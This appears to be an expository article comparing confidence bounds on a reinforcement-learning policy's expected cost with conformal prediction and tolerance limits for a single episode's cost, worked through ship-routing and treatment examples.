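# Prediction intervals for a single episode and confidence intervals for a policy's expected cost

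## What an interval for a policy's cost can be about

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Its central object is the policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, or gives each available action a probability. A policy might steer a ship, adjust a patient's treatment from visit to visit or choose the next video for a viewer. People usually want to know what a new policy will cost before they use it, and often they cannot test it first. Off-policy evaluation estimates that cost from records of a different policy.

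Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the Singapore Strait as an example. Ships there move through narrow, crowded lanes and change speed or heading to stay out of restricted zones and away from one another. Nobody can let an untested policy learn by trial and error there, but the traffic generates a continuous record of positions, speeds and headings. Researchers call this logged data, meaning a record of the situations that arose, the actions that followed, and the results. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the log, here the habits of the ships' crews. The target policy is the one that researchers want to evaluate using the log.

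An episode is one complete run of a policy from a starting state to the end, such as a passage through the strait or one patient's course of treatment. Each step can incur a cost, say one point for every minute spent too close to another vessel, and the episode cost, C, is the sum over the run. A safety constraint limits cost to a budget, d. In the standard formulation, which Brahmanage and Kumar adopt, the policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within the budget. They also discount later costs so that these count for less, but a plain sum is enough here. Many authors work with rewards and "returns" instead of costs, which makes low values the bad ones but doesn't change the statistics.

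### A distribution, and a draw from it

Two runs of the same policy usually cost different amounts, because the weather and traffic differ and the policy may itself randomise. The distribution of C, meaning the possible costs and their probabilities, stays the same. The policy and its environment determine that distribution, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

Three properties of the distribution matter most for safety. The expected cost J is its mean. The 95% quantile is the smallest amount that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. The exceedance probability, P(C > d), is the chance that an episode's cost C is more than the budget d. It is at most 5% exactly when the 95% quantile is no higher than the budget. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) first estimate the function F(c) = P(C ≤ c), then use it to compute the mean, the quantiles and the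 tail average (the mean cost of the worst share of episodes).

All of these are fixed numbers, even when they are unknown. The next episode's cost is a new random draw from the distribution F, so even someone who knew F exactly could not know its value in advance.

Two invented policies, each with a budget of 25, illustrate the difference. Policy A costs 5 in 96% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 4%. Policy B costs 5 in 80% of episodes and 60 in the other 20%.

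| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost J | 44.8 | 16 |
| Exceedance probability (budget 25) | 4% | 20% |
| 95% quantile | 5 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 195 | 22 |

The means are weighted sums: 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 44.8 for A, and 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 60 = 16 for B. Policy A is over budget on average, although 96% of its episodes cost only 5. Policy B is well under budget on average but exceeds the budget in one episode in five. Policy A's 95% quantile is 5, far below its mean, because the episodes that cost 1,000 make up only the top 4% of the distribution. In a bell curve, the 95% quantile would be above the mean.

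### Confidence, prediction and tolerance

The concern is that costs may be too high, so the interval's upper limit, U, which is computed from data, matters most. Calling U a "95%" limit can mean three different things.

A confidence bound on the expected cost satisfies

P(J ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the data are random in this statement. J is fixed, but U depends on which episodes were collected. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each collected their own log and applied the same method, at least 95% of them in the long run would get a U at least as large as J. The same kind of statement can be made about any other fixed number, including the exceedance probability.

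A prediction limit satisfies

P(C_new ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α,

where C_new is the cost of the next episode. Now two things are random, the data behind U and the new episode. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, describe their aim in just these terms: standard off-policy evaluation seeks a confidence interval for the expected outcome under the target policy, and they want an interval that covers the outcome itself. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, have the same aim for treatments. Each episode in their medical example is a patient, and the interval gives a range for what will happen to the next one. Both groups use conformal prediction, which sets limits from the ranks of calibration data, the episodes held back from model fitting.

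Lizotte and Tahmasebi (2017), in *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, point out that the probability in a prediction limit covers one additional observation and does not guarantee what share of the population lies inside the interval. They imagine a method whose intervals contain the whole population half the time and 90% of it the other half. It is a valid 95% prediction method, and so is one whose intervals always contain exactly 95%. The difference matters to a team that collects one log, computes one limit and then runs ten thousand voyages under it. With the first method, the team might have a limit that one voyage in ten exceeds, even though the method is valid at 95%. This averaged guarantee is usually called marginal coverage. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, explains that the average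 is over the calibration data and the new observation together.

A tolerance limit removes that uncertainty by nesting one probability inside another:

P( P(C_new ≤ U | data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the share of future episodes that cost no more than U, with the data held fixed. The outer probability is taken over the data alone. With ε and δ both at 5%, the guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of future episodes will cost no more than U. In the example with contents of 100% and 90%, the method meets this guarantee only half the time, so it is a valid prediction method but not a valid tolerance method.

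A tolerance limit is a confidence bound, even though its formula includes a future episode. At least 95% of episodes cost no more than U exactly when U is at or above the 95% quantile, so the limit is a confidence bound on that quantile, which is a fixed number, like J. A tolerance limit also gives a prediction guarantee at a slightly lower level. Hulsman shows that the next outcome falls inside the limit with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ), which is 90.25% when ε and δ are both 5%.

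### What more data changes

Suppose Policy B itself produced 400 episodes. Costs under B have a standard deviation of 22, so their average over 400 episodes has a standard error of 22/√400 = 1.1. By the usual normal approximation, the 95% upper bound on the mean is 1.645 standard errors above the sample average. If that average is 16, the bound is 16 + 1.645 × 1.1 = 17.8. The bound approaches the true mean as the number of episodes grows. With the same sample average, it would be 16.9 for 1,600 episodes and 16.4 for 10,000.

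The 95% prediction limit for the same policy is 60 at both 400 and 10,000 episodes. One episode in five costs 60, so any lower limit would fail at least 20% of the time, and learning more about Policy B doesn't make the cost of its next episode less variable. A two-sided 95% prediction interval also has to include both 5 and 60, however many episodes are observed. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), which addresses a dispute over forecasts of violent reoffending, gives the rule of thumb that quadrupling a sample roughly halves the width of a confidence interval and leaves a prediction interval virtually unaffected.

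A valid prediction limit includes a margin for the possibility that a small sample misrepresents the policy, and this margin shrinks as episodes accumulate. The limit then approaches a quantile, 60 for Policy B and 5 for Policy A, rather than the mean. A tolerance limit approaches the same quantile. A bound on the exceedance probability, like the bound on the mean, approaches the quantity it bounds. If 80 of the 400 episodes overshoot the budget, the approximate 95% upper bound is 23.3%, and it approaches 20% with more data if the overshoot rate stays the same.

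The number of episodes needed for a tight bound on the mean depends heavily on the policy. Policy A's costs have a standard deviation of 195, so A would need about 31,000 episodes to reach the margin that B reaches with 400. The normal approximation is also much less reliable for A. In a sample of 50 episodes, there is a 13% chance (0.96 to the power 50) that every one costs 5. When that happens, the sample has no variation and the formula gives an upper bound of 5, although the true mean is 44.8. With 50 episodes, the nominal 95% bound therefore fails at least 13% of the time.

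### When the log comes from another policy

So far the data have come from the target policy itself. In off-policy evaluation they come from a different policy, the behaviour policy, so the logged costs can be higher or lower than the target policy's would be. If the behaviour policy was more cautious than the target, high-cost episodes will be rarer in the log than they would be under the target policy. The mean and quantiles estimated from the logged costs are then those of the behaviour policy rather than the target.

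The classic correction gives each logged episode a weight, the importance ratio: how much likelier the episode is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) for the same probability under the behaviour policy. For an episode with steps 1 to T, the ratio is

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)].

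The probability of a whole episode also depends on where it starts and on how the environment responds to each action, but these factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one episode probability is divided by the other. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the product of the action ratios therefore equals the ratio of the two episode probabilities, and that weighting by it gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's mean without a model of the currents or the other ships.

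In this example, a passage has two steps. At each step the ship either slows down or holds its speed, and holding speed costs 10. The behaviour policy chooses between these actions by a fair coin toss at each step. The target policy slows down with probability 0.8 at the first step and 0.9 at the second.

| Episode | Probability under behaviour policy | Probability under target policy | Importance ratio | Cost |
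|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.6 × 1.8 = 2.88 | 0 |
| slow, hold | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 10 |
| hold, slow | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 | 10 |
| hold, hold | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 20 |

In a large log the four kinds of episode are equally common, and the plain average cost is 10. Multiplying each cost by its ratio before averaging gives (0 + 3.2 + 7.2 + 1.6)/4 = 3, which is the target policy's true expected cost. Chandak and colleagues use the same ratios to estimate the probability that an episode costs no more than a given amount. Repeating this for every amount gives the whole distribution of costs under the target policy. In the example, 75% of logged episodes cost 10 or less, and the weighted share is (2.88 + 0.32 + 0.72)/4 = 98%, which is also correct for the target policy.

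The method requires that any action the target policy might take has some chance of appearing under the behaviour policy, because otherwise the log holds no evidence about that action. The analyst also has to know the behaviour policy's probabilities. Nobody knows these for a ship's crew. The usual solution, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, is to estimate them from the log, but this adds another source of error.

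Long episodes are harder because the ratio is a product over steps. Even if every action is at most K times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, the ratio for an episode of T steps can reach K to the power T. In Jiang and Xie's guarantee, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows at that rate. They call this the curse of horizon and give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy tosses a coin at every step and the target policy always chooses the same action. Over 20 steps, an episode that matches the target policy throughout has a ratio of 2²⁰, a little over a million, and every other episode has a ratio of zero. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the weighted average would estimate the target policy's expected cost as exactly zero.

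## The case for bounding the expected cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning applies the budget to a policy's expected cost, J, so a bound on J certifies the constraint as researchers usually write it. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as feasible if its expected episode cost is at most the budget, J ≤ d. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constraint with discounted costs. Both papers study offline safe reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must use only a fixed log to find a high-reward policy that stays within the budget.

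### Means add up

The expected cost of an episode is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, even if the steps are dependent, and the expected cost of 1,000 episodes is 1,000 J. Quantiles don't generally add like this. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each of which costs 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. The 95% quantile of each step's cost is 0, but the chance that at least one step costs 100 is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of the episode's cost is 100. The expected cost is 4 for each step and 8 for the episode.

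Dynamic programming relies on this additivity. Working back from the end of the episode, it computes the expected future cost of a state as the expected cost of the next step plus the expected future cost of the state that follows, so it needs only one number per state. An algorithm that computes the chance of exceeding the budget also has to track the running total as part of the state, because a ship that has already used 24 of its 25 points is much closer to a violation than a ship in the same position that has used none.

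Additivity also helps in the search for a policy. Chemingui and colleagues replace each step's reward r with r − λc plus a constant, where c is the step's cost and λ is the weight given to cost. Any ordinary offline algorithm can then maximise the new reward. A second algorithm raises λ when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget.

### How benchmarks judge safety

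Both groups tested their methods on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 tasks with logged data, many involving simulated robots, cars and drones. Su and colleagues ran their finished policies in the simulators and averaged the costs over three cost limits, 20 evaluation episodes and three random seeds. They counted a policy as safe if its normalised cost was below 1, meaning that the average was under the limit. Their method was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks. On one of those 35 tasks it scored 0.96, close enough to 1 that an interval would have been useful, but the results table has no intervals.

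Twenty episodes can easily miss a rare high-cost episode. Policy A has a 44% chance of completing 20 episodes without one, and it would then look safe.

A team with only a log cannot run the policy in a simulator, so it has to rely on off-policy evaluation. Chemingui and colleagues call these procedures highly unstable and designed the practical version of their algorithm to avoid them. The benchmark therefore uses the same mean-cost criterion as the constraint, but it doesn't show how to certify a policy before anyone runs it.

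### Estimating J from another policy's episodes

Importance sampling, the weighting method from the two-step ship example, is the usual starting point. Write τ for a possible episode, and P_π(τ) and P_β(τ) for its probabilities under the target and behaviour policies. Then

J = Σ P_π(τ) C(τ) = Σ P_β(τ) × [P_π(τ)/P_β(τ)] × C(τ) = E_β[ρC].

The first expression is the definition of the mean. The second multiplies and divides each term by P_β(τ), which changes nothing. What results is an average over episodes of the behaviour policy, and those are the episodes in the log. The estimate from n logged episodes,

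Ĵ = (ρ₁C₁ + ρ₂C₂ + … + ρₙCₙ)/n,

therefore has expectation J for any n, large or small.

Episodes that only the target policy can produce are missing from the sum. Because costs are never negative, the estimate is then too low on average, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. For rewards, an estimate that is too low is conservative, and *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that its lower bound on expected reward remains valid when these episodes are missing.

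### How the ratio grows with the length of the episode

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Jiang and Xie's example of the curse of horizon involved a target policy that always takes the same action, but the problem also arises when the two policies are fairly similar. Suppose the behaviour policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the target policy takes the first with probability 0.75. Taking the first action multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and taking the second multiplies it by 0.5. If an episode contains only first actions, its ratio is about 58 after 10 steps and 3,325 after 20.

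The noise depends on the average squared ratio. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the single-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, this average is its one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. In the coin example, the one-step value is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25.

| Steps | Largest ratio | Average squared ratio | Episodes for a standard error of 0.01 |
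|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 9.3 | 83,000 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 87 | 860,000 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 billion | 49 trillion |

The last column gives the number of logged episodes needed to estimate even the average ratio, whose true value is always 1, to within about 1%.

### A bound that holds for any sample size

Thomas and colleagues set out to bound a policy's mean performance without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. They rescale each episode's return to lie between 0 and 1 and compute a lower bound on its mean. A team with a cost budget can use the same method if it knows the highest cost M that an episode can reach. Give each episode the score R = (M − C)/M, which is 1 for an episode that costs nothing and 0 for the worst possible one. The mean score is 1 − J/M, so a lower bound L on it gives an upper bound on the expected cost:

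J ≤ M(1 − L).

The method first multiplies each logged episode's score by its importance ratio, X = ρR. These weighted scores have the right mean and are never negative, but a few of them can be enormous. The first test used 100,000 episodes of at most 20 steps from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The weighted scores averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, while the largest possible value was over a billion.

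Standard concentration inequalities, which bound how far a sample average can be from the true mean, work badly on such data. The lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is the average minus b√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where b is the largest possible value. Here that bound is −5,831,000, although the quantity cannot be less than 0.

The authors' solution is to cap every weighted score at a threshold c, so that Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. With one threshold for all episodes, their bound is

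L = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where Ȳ is the average of the capped scores and s is their standard deviation. The second term is the price of not knowing the distribution, and it grows with c. A high threshold makes it large, while a low threshold discards too much of the real score. In the mountain-car data the best threshold was around 100, at which the second term is only about 0.009. The threshold must not depend on the data that produce the bound, so the authors choose it with one twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest.

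| Method | 95% lower bound, mountain car |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein (uses the sample variance) | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the whole sample distribution) | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Costs need the conversion to R because capping the weighted costs themselves would lower their mean, and an upper bound on that lowered mean might be below J. But the conversion gives a loose bound when M is large. The mountain-car bound was 0.037 below the sample average. If M were 1,000, a gap of that size would add 37 to the bound on cost, more than the whole budget of 25.

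The second experiment used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, built from the site's data. An existing advertising policy generated episodes of 20 decisions each. It averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode, and the proposed replacement averaged 0.086. With 2 million episodes from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, barely enough to establish an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Logs of this size were realistic for the site, which had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but would not be for a hospital.

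### Deploy or refuse

A team can use a bound as a safety test by committing to a rule for acting on it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use about one fifth of the log for training and the rest for testing. They search for a promising policy using only the training data, then compute a lower bound on its performance from the test data. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". The chance of returning a policy that performs below the required level is at most δ. For a cost budget d, the equivalent rule is to deploy only if the upper bound on J is at most d.

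A refusal doesn't mean the policy is unsafe, since the log may be too small. It is also important to test only one candidate. If a team tested two policies on the same data and deployed whichever passed, the chance of error could be as high as 2δ. Repeated rounds of improvement have the same problem. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound on the chance of at least one error in k rounds to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

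### Narrower intervals, stronger assumptions

The concentration bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is often much too cautious. Thomas and colleagues compared it with two approximate methods. Student's t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed, which becomes reasonable in large samples. Their bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the observed data and uses the variation among the samples' averages to set the bound. The researchers call an algorithm that uses either method "semi-safe" because its guarantee depends on an assumption that is reasonable but usually false.

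A 95% bound is allowed to fail 5% of the time, but the concentration bound never failed in 100,000 trials at each sample size on a skewed distribution. The bootstrap failed about 5% of the time at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. The t-test failed less often than that on small samples and approached 5% as they grew. The bootstrap also needed far less data and could approve a better policy with as few as 50 episodes. On mountain car, the concentration bound needed 900 episodes in its basic form and 400 with a more careful search for a candidate policy.

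These results are less reassuring for costs than they appear, because they concern lower bounds on quantities with a long upper tail. Small samples from such distributions usually miss the largest values, so their averages tend to be low. A low average does not invalidate a lower bound, but it can put an upper bound below the true mean, which is how the normal approximation fails for Policy A in small samples.

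Later bootstrap methods rely less on importance ratios. Exact bounds require too much data for fields such as robotics, so *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) applies the bootstrap to estimates that use a learned model of the environment. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also learn a model, by counting how often each action in the log leads from one state to another. They then generate complete new episodes from it and measure how much the estimate of J varies. This works even when the log contains only fragments of episodes. The interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the log grows, if there are finitely many states and actions and the log covers those the target policy uses.

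The normal approximation is also still common, usually with a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines importance ratios with a learned prediction of future reward or cost. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the usual interval of about two standard errors either side is valid in large samples if the errors in the learned ratios and the learned prediction both shrink faster than N to the power −1/4, where N is the amount of data. Flexible machine-learning models can sometimes meet this condition because the required rate is slower than the N to the power −1/2 of an ordinary average.

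### Ratios for states instead of episodes

The exponential growth comes from reweighting whole episodes, and J doesn't require that. Because J is a sum of expected step costs, it is enough to know how often each policy takes each action in each state. Let m_π,t(s, a) be the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and m_β,t(s, a) the same probability for the behaviour policy. Then

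J = Σ_t E_β[ m_π,t(s_t, a_t)/m_β,t(s_t, a_t) × c_t ].

Researchers call these marginalised ratios. If the coin example has only one state, the marginalised ratio at step 20 is still 1.5 or 0.5, while the episode ratio can be 3,325. Wang and colleagues give a large-sample variance for a related estimator in which squared marginalised ratios appear in a sum with one term per step, so the ratios are not multiplied together over the episode.

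The gain depends on the recorded state including everything that affects what happens next. If a ship's log omits a failing engine, two ships in the same recorded state can have very different futures, and the ratio for that state will be wrong for both. The analyst must also estimate the ratios, because even someone who knows both policies exactly doesn't know how often each reaches a given state. The log must still cover every state and action that the target policy uses.

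A marginalised ratio also loses information about how costs combine within an episode. Chen and colleagues describe this as giving up the trajectory to avoid dependence on the horizon. Two policies can have the same average cost at every step but very different chances of exceeding the budget, so Chandak and colleagues use ratios for complete episodes to estimate the whole distribution.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds a confidence interval from ratios of this kind, using long-run visit frequencies with later steps discounted. The target policy's visits to each state and action must equal its starts there plus its arrivals from elsewhere. CoinDICE finds ratios that satisfy this balance condition on the logged data and uses them to estimate J. It then lets the weights on the logged transitions vary slightly from equality, within a limit set by a chi-squared quantile. The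 lowest and highest values of J that result are the ends of the interval.

CoinDICE doesn't need to know the behaviour policy. Its coverage approaches the stated level in large samples if the logged transitions are independent, the optimisation problem has a single solution, and the chosen features are rich enough to represent the target policy's expected future reward. CoinDICE also proves a version for finite samples, but reports that it is conservative and uses the large-sample version in its experiments.

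Those experiments had 200 trials per setting. CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the stated level, on both FrozenLake (a small grid world with 100-step episodes) and Taxi (2,000 states and 500-step episodes). Coverage was worse on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where the method used a neural network and 25 episodes. The CoinDICE paper says the optimisation probably stopped short of the true solution. It also measured Reacher coverage against the median estimate of many networks trained on logged data, so that test would not reveal an error shared by all the networks.

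### The field in 2025 and 2026

No single interval has become standard. Shi sorts the available methods into concentration inequalities, normal approximations, bootstraps and empirical likelihood, which includes CoinDICE. Wang and colleagues still describe high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped. Newer methods are mostly designed to get more from limited data. *PERRY* (2025), for instance, constructs confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives a finite-sample error bound for a standard estimator. The bound depends on how well the log covers the target policy, and analysts can compute this coverage measure from the data. However, the bound omits constant factors, so it cannot be compared directly with a budget.

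The deploy-or-refuse rule also appears in other work. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises teams whose logs cover a new policy poorly to estimate an interval for its value and postpone deployment until they have more data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that draw N answers and keep the best one. It uses normal-approximation intervals to choose N and keeps N = 1 unless the lower bound on the improvement is positive for some larger N.

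### Does the spread matter?

All of these intervals are for the mean. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that such methods ignore the variability of the outcome itself. For example, with enough data, the upper confidence bound on Policy B's expected cost will fall below a budget of 25, even though one episode in five exceeds that budget.

The strongest argument for bounding the expected cost is that variation between episodes averages out for an operator who pays the total bill. Over 10,000 episodes with a combined budget of 250,000, Policy B costs about 160,000, with a standard deviation of 2,200, so its expensive episodes do not threaten the budget. Policy A costs about 448,000, with a standard deviation of 19,500, and is almost certain to exceed it. Yet A's 95% quantile for a single episode is only 5, so an operator who looked only at that quantile would choose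 A and overspend by nearly 200,000 on average.

This reply assumes that there are many episodes and that they are roughly independent. Policy B has a 12% chance of exceeding a combined budget of 250 over 10 episodes, but a less than one in 1,000 chance of exceeding a budget of 2,500 over 100 episodes. The reply also assumes that a saving in one episode can make up for an overrun in another. That is reasonable for fuel or money, but not when each episode is a different patient and the cost is harm, because a good result for one patient doesn't make up for harm to another.

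## The case for predicting the next episode's cost

A patient goes through a course of treatment once. Suppose Policy B chose the treatment, and the cost were the number of days of side effects. Four in five patients would have 5 days and the fifth would have 60, so the expected cost would be 16 days, though no patient would have exactly 16. Researchers who favour prediction intervals are concerned with individual patients like these. Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, argue that average effects often hide differences between groups, and that the real aim is often to know what a treatment will do for one individual.

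An operator may need to predict how a single episode will turn out. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, Dietterich and Hostetler (2022) imagine someone sending a robot across a campus to fetch breakfast. Before pressing "GO", the owner wants to know how this trip is likely to go, given today's weather and the battery's charge. The average over all trips isn't specific to those conditions, and an explanation of what went wrong comes too late.

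Predicting the next episode's cost also helps anyone who has to set money aside. One of Dietterich and Hostetler's test problems is the control of tamarisk, an invasive plant that has spread along rivers in the western United States. A manager who sees a wide range of possible costs could borrow money for the early years, or give up on the river and spend the money elsewhere.

The argument is stronger when costs are skewed, because a few extreme episodes can dominate the mean. Policy A is an extreme case of this. Zhang and colleagues found a skewed distribution in how often users of a short-video app searched for something, with a few very heavy users stretching it far to the right.

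Two episodes with the same starting situation can cost very different amounts. Only a prediction interval covers this variation, although a bound on the mean can also take the starting situation into account. A conformal prediction limit also needs fewer assumptions than the concentration bound on expected cost, because it doesn't require a maximum possible cost, and it can work with a handful of episodes.

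### The rank argument

Suppose a team has n calibration episodes from the policy it plans to use, and sorts their costs from lowest to highest, C₍₁₎ ≤ C₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ C₍ₙ₎. If these episodes and the next one all come from the same policy under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes the next one from the others in advance, so its cost is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 costs.

The new cost is no higher than C₍ₖ₎ exactly when it ranks k-th or lower among the n + 1, leaving ties aside. That happens with probability k/(n + 1). For a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − α, the team therefore takes

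U = C₍ₖ₎, with k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

Nine passages through the strait might cost 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14, 22 and 41. For an 80% limit, k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-lowest cost is 22, so the tenth passage has an 80% chance of costing 22 or less. The 90% limit is the ninth-lowest cost, 41. A 95% limit would need a tenth-lowest cost, but there are only nine, so the limit is infinite. For the limit to be finite, α must be at least 1/(n + 1).

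The "+ 1" matters in small samples. With ten logged passages, a new passage has only an 8/11 (73%) chance of staying below the eighth-lowest cost, even though 80% of the logged costs are at or below it. For an 80% limit, the formula therefore selects the ninth-lowest cost.

The argument uses only the order of the costs, so their distribution can have any shape. If the most expensive of the nine passages had cost 4,100 instead of 41, the average would have risen from 13 to 464, but the 80% limit would still be 22. This makes the limit reliable for skewed costs, but it also means the limit does not show how bad the worst episodes are. For instance, once the log is large, policy A's 95% limit does not reflect the episodes that cost 1,000.

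Ties between episode costs can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), but with many ties it can be much higher. Dietterich and Hostetler saw this in battles in the video game StarCraft 2, which they scored by adding one for each unit destroyed and subtracting one for each unit lost. Some intervals with targets of 90% and 95% covered 98% of episodes and were needlessly wide. Adding a little random noise to the scores broke the ties and solved the problem.

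### Using what is known at the start

A single limit for all passages is wasteful if storms make some of them much more expensive. Split conformal prediction deals with this by dividing the log in two. The team fits a model to the training part that predicts an episode's cost from its starting context x, such as the weather and traffic. It then uses the calibration part to measure how far off the model is. With f(x) for the predicted cost, each calibration episode gets a score

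V = C − f(x),

and the limit for a new episode is f(x) plus the k-th lowest score, with k as before. If the model predicts 6 for a calm day and 20 for a storm, and the k-th lowest score is 7, the limits are 13 and 27. With a budget of 25, the team might let the ship sail in calm weather and hold it back in the storm.

The rank argument now applies to the scores, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right. If a model always predicts 10 too little, its scores are 10 higher and the limit stays the same. A poor model can still make the interval wider. The calibration episodes must be separate from the training episodes, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, which would make the scores too low.

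Many methods predict a low and a high quantile instead of a single cost, so that the interval can be wider for starting states that are harder to predict. The score is then how far the actual cost falls outside the predicted range.

### Predicting a whole episode

Dietterich and Hostetler predict the running total at every step, not just the final cost. A manager who pays for tamarisk control year by year needs these predictions. Separate intervals for 50 steps would each need a level of 99.8% to guarantee 90% coverage for the whole episode. This would make them wider than necessary, because an episode that is expensive at step 20 is usually still expensive at step 21.

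The joint method reduces each calibration episode to one score. A model first uses the starting state to predict a range for each step. The score is the episode's largest overshoot beyond its range at any step, relative to the typical overshoot at that step. The rank argument gives a limit on the score, and the method widens the range at every step accordingly. In a simulation with ten strongly correlated quantities and an 80% target, separate intervals were 33% wider than joint ones.

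In the two main experiments, the same fixed policy produced the training, calibration and test episodes. The tamarisk problem was a simulated river network with seven stretches, observed for 50 steps. The StarCraft battles lasted 57 steps, with reinforcements of unknown size arriving partway through. The researchers tried four target levels from 80% to 99% and four data sizes from 250 to 2,000, and measured coverage on 5,000 new episodes.

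| Method | Tamarisk: settings that met the target | StarCraft: settings that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantiles without calibration | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Conformal interval | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Conformal interval with an extra margin | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The test was lenient, since a setting passed if the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for its coverage reached the target. Even so, the uncalibrated quantiles failed every time. The extra margin allows for the chance that a particular calibration set gives too low a limit, and in StarCraft the intervals passed only with that margin. Dietterich and Hostetler recommend at least 500 episodes for reasonably tight intervals.

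Marginal coverage averages over starting contexts as well as over calibration sets and the other chance events in a new episode, so it can hold overall while failing badly for some starts. In StarCraft, with a 90% target and the extra margin, at most 10% of episodes should have fallen outside the interval. But when the policy's team began with at least ten more units than its opponent, 13 of the 21 possible starting line-ups had failure rates significantly above 10%. With 20 units against 7, the rate was 38%. An operator about to start such a battle would be wrong to treat the interval as a 90% forecast for it. No method can guarantee coverage for every start without further assumptions, but developers with enough data can calibrate separately for different groups of starts.

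### When the log comes from another policy

The rank argument fails if a different policy produced the log. When the behaviour policy is more cautious than the target policy, the new cost is more likely to rank near the top. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the equal chances with unequal ones. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to a change of policy. In a contextual bandit, each episode consists of a context, a single action chosen by the policy, and an outcome.

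Imagine the n logged outcomes and the new one in a single pile, with no labels. An outcome that is three times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy is three times as likely to be the new one as an outcome that is equally likely under both. Each outcome therefore gets the weight

w(x, y) = P_π(y | x) / P_β(y | x),

where x is the starting context and y is the outcome (here the cost).

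Tibshirani and colleagues had considered a change in the contexts alone, such as a stormier season, where a weight that depends only on x is enough. When the policy changes instead, the ships set out in the same conditions as before, but different actions lead to different costs, so the weight has to depend on y as well.

The weight is closely related to the importance ratio ρ. Several different episodes can have the same start and the same cost, and w(x, y) is the average of their ratios under the behaviour policy:

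w(x, y) = E_β[ρ | x, y].

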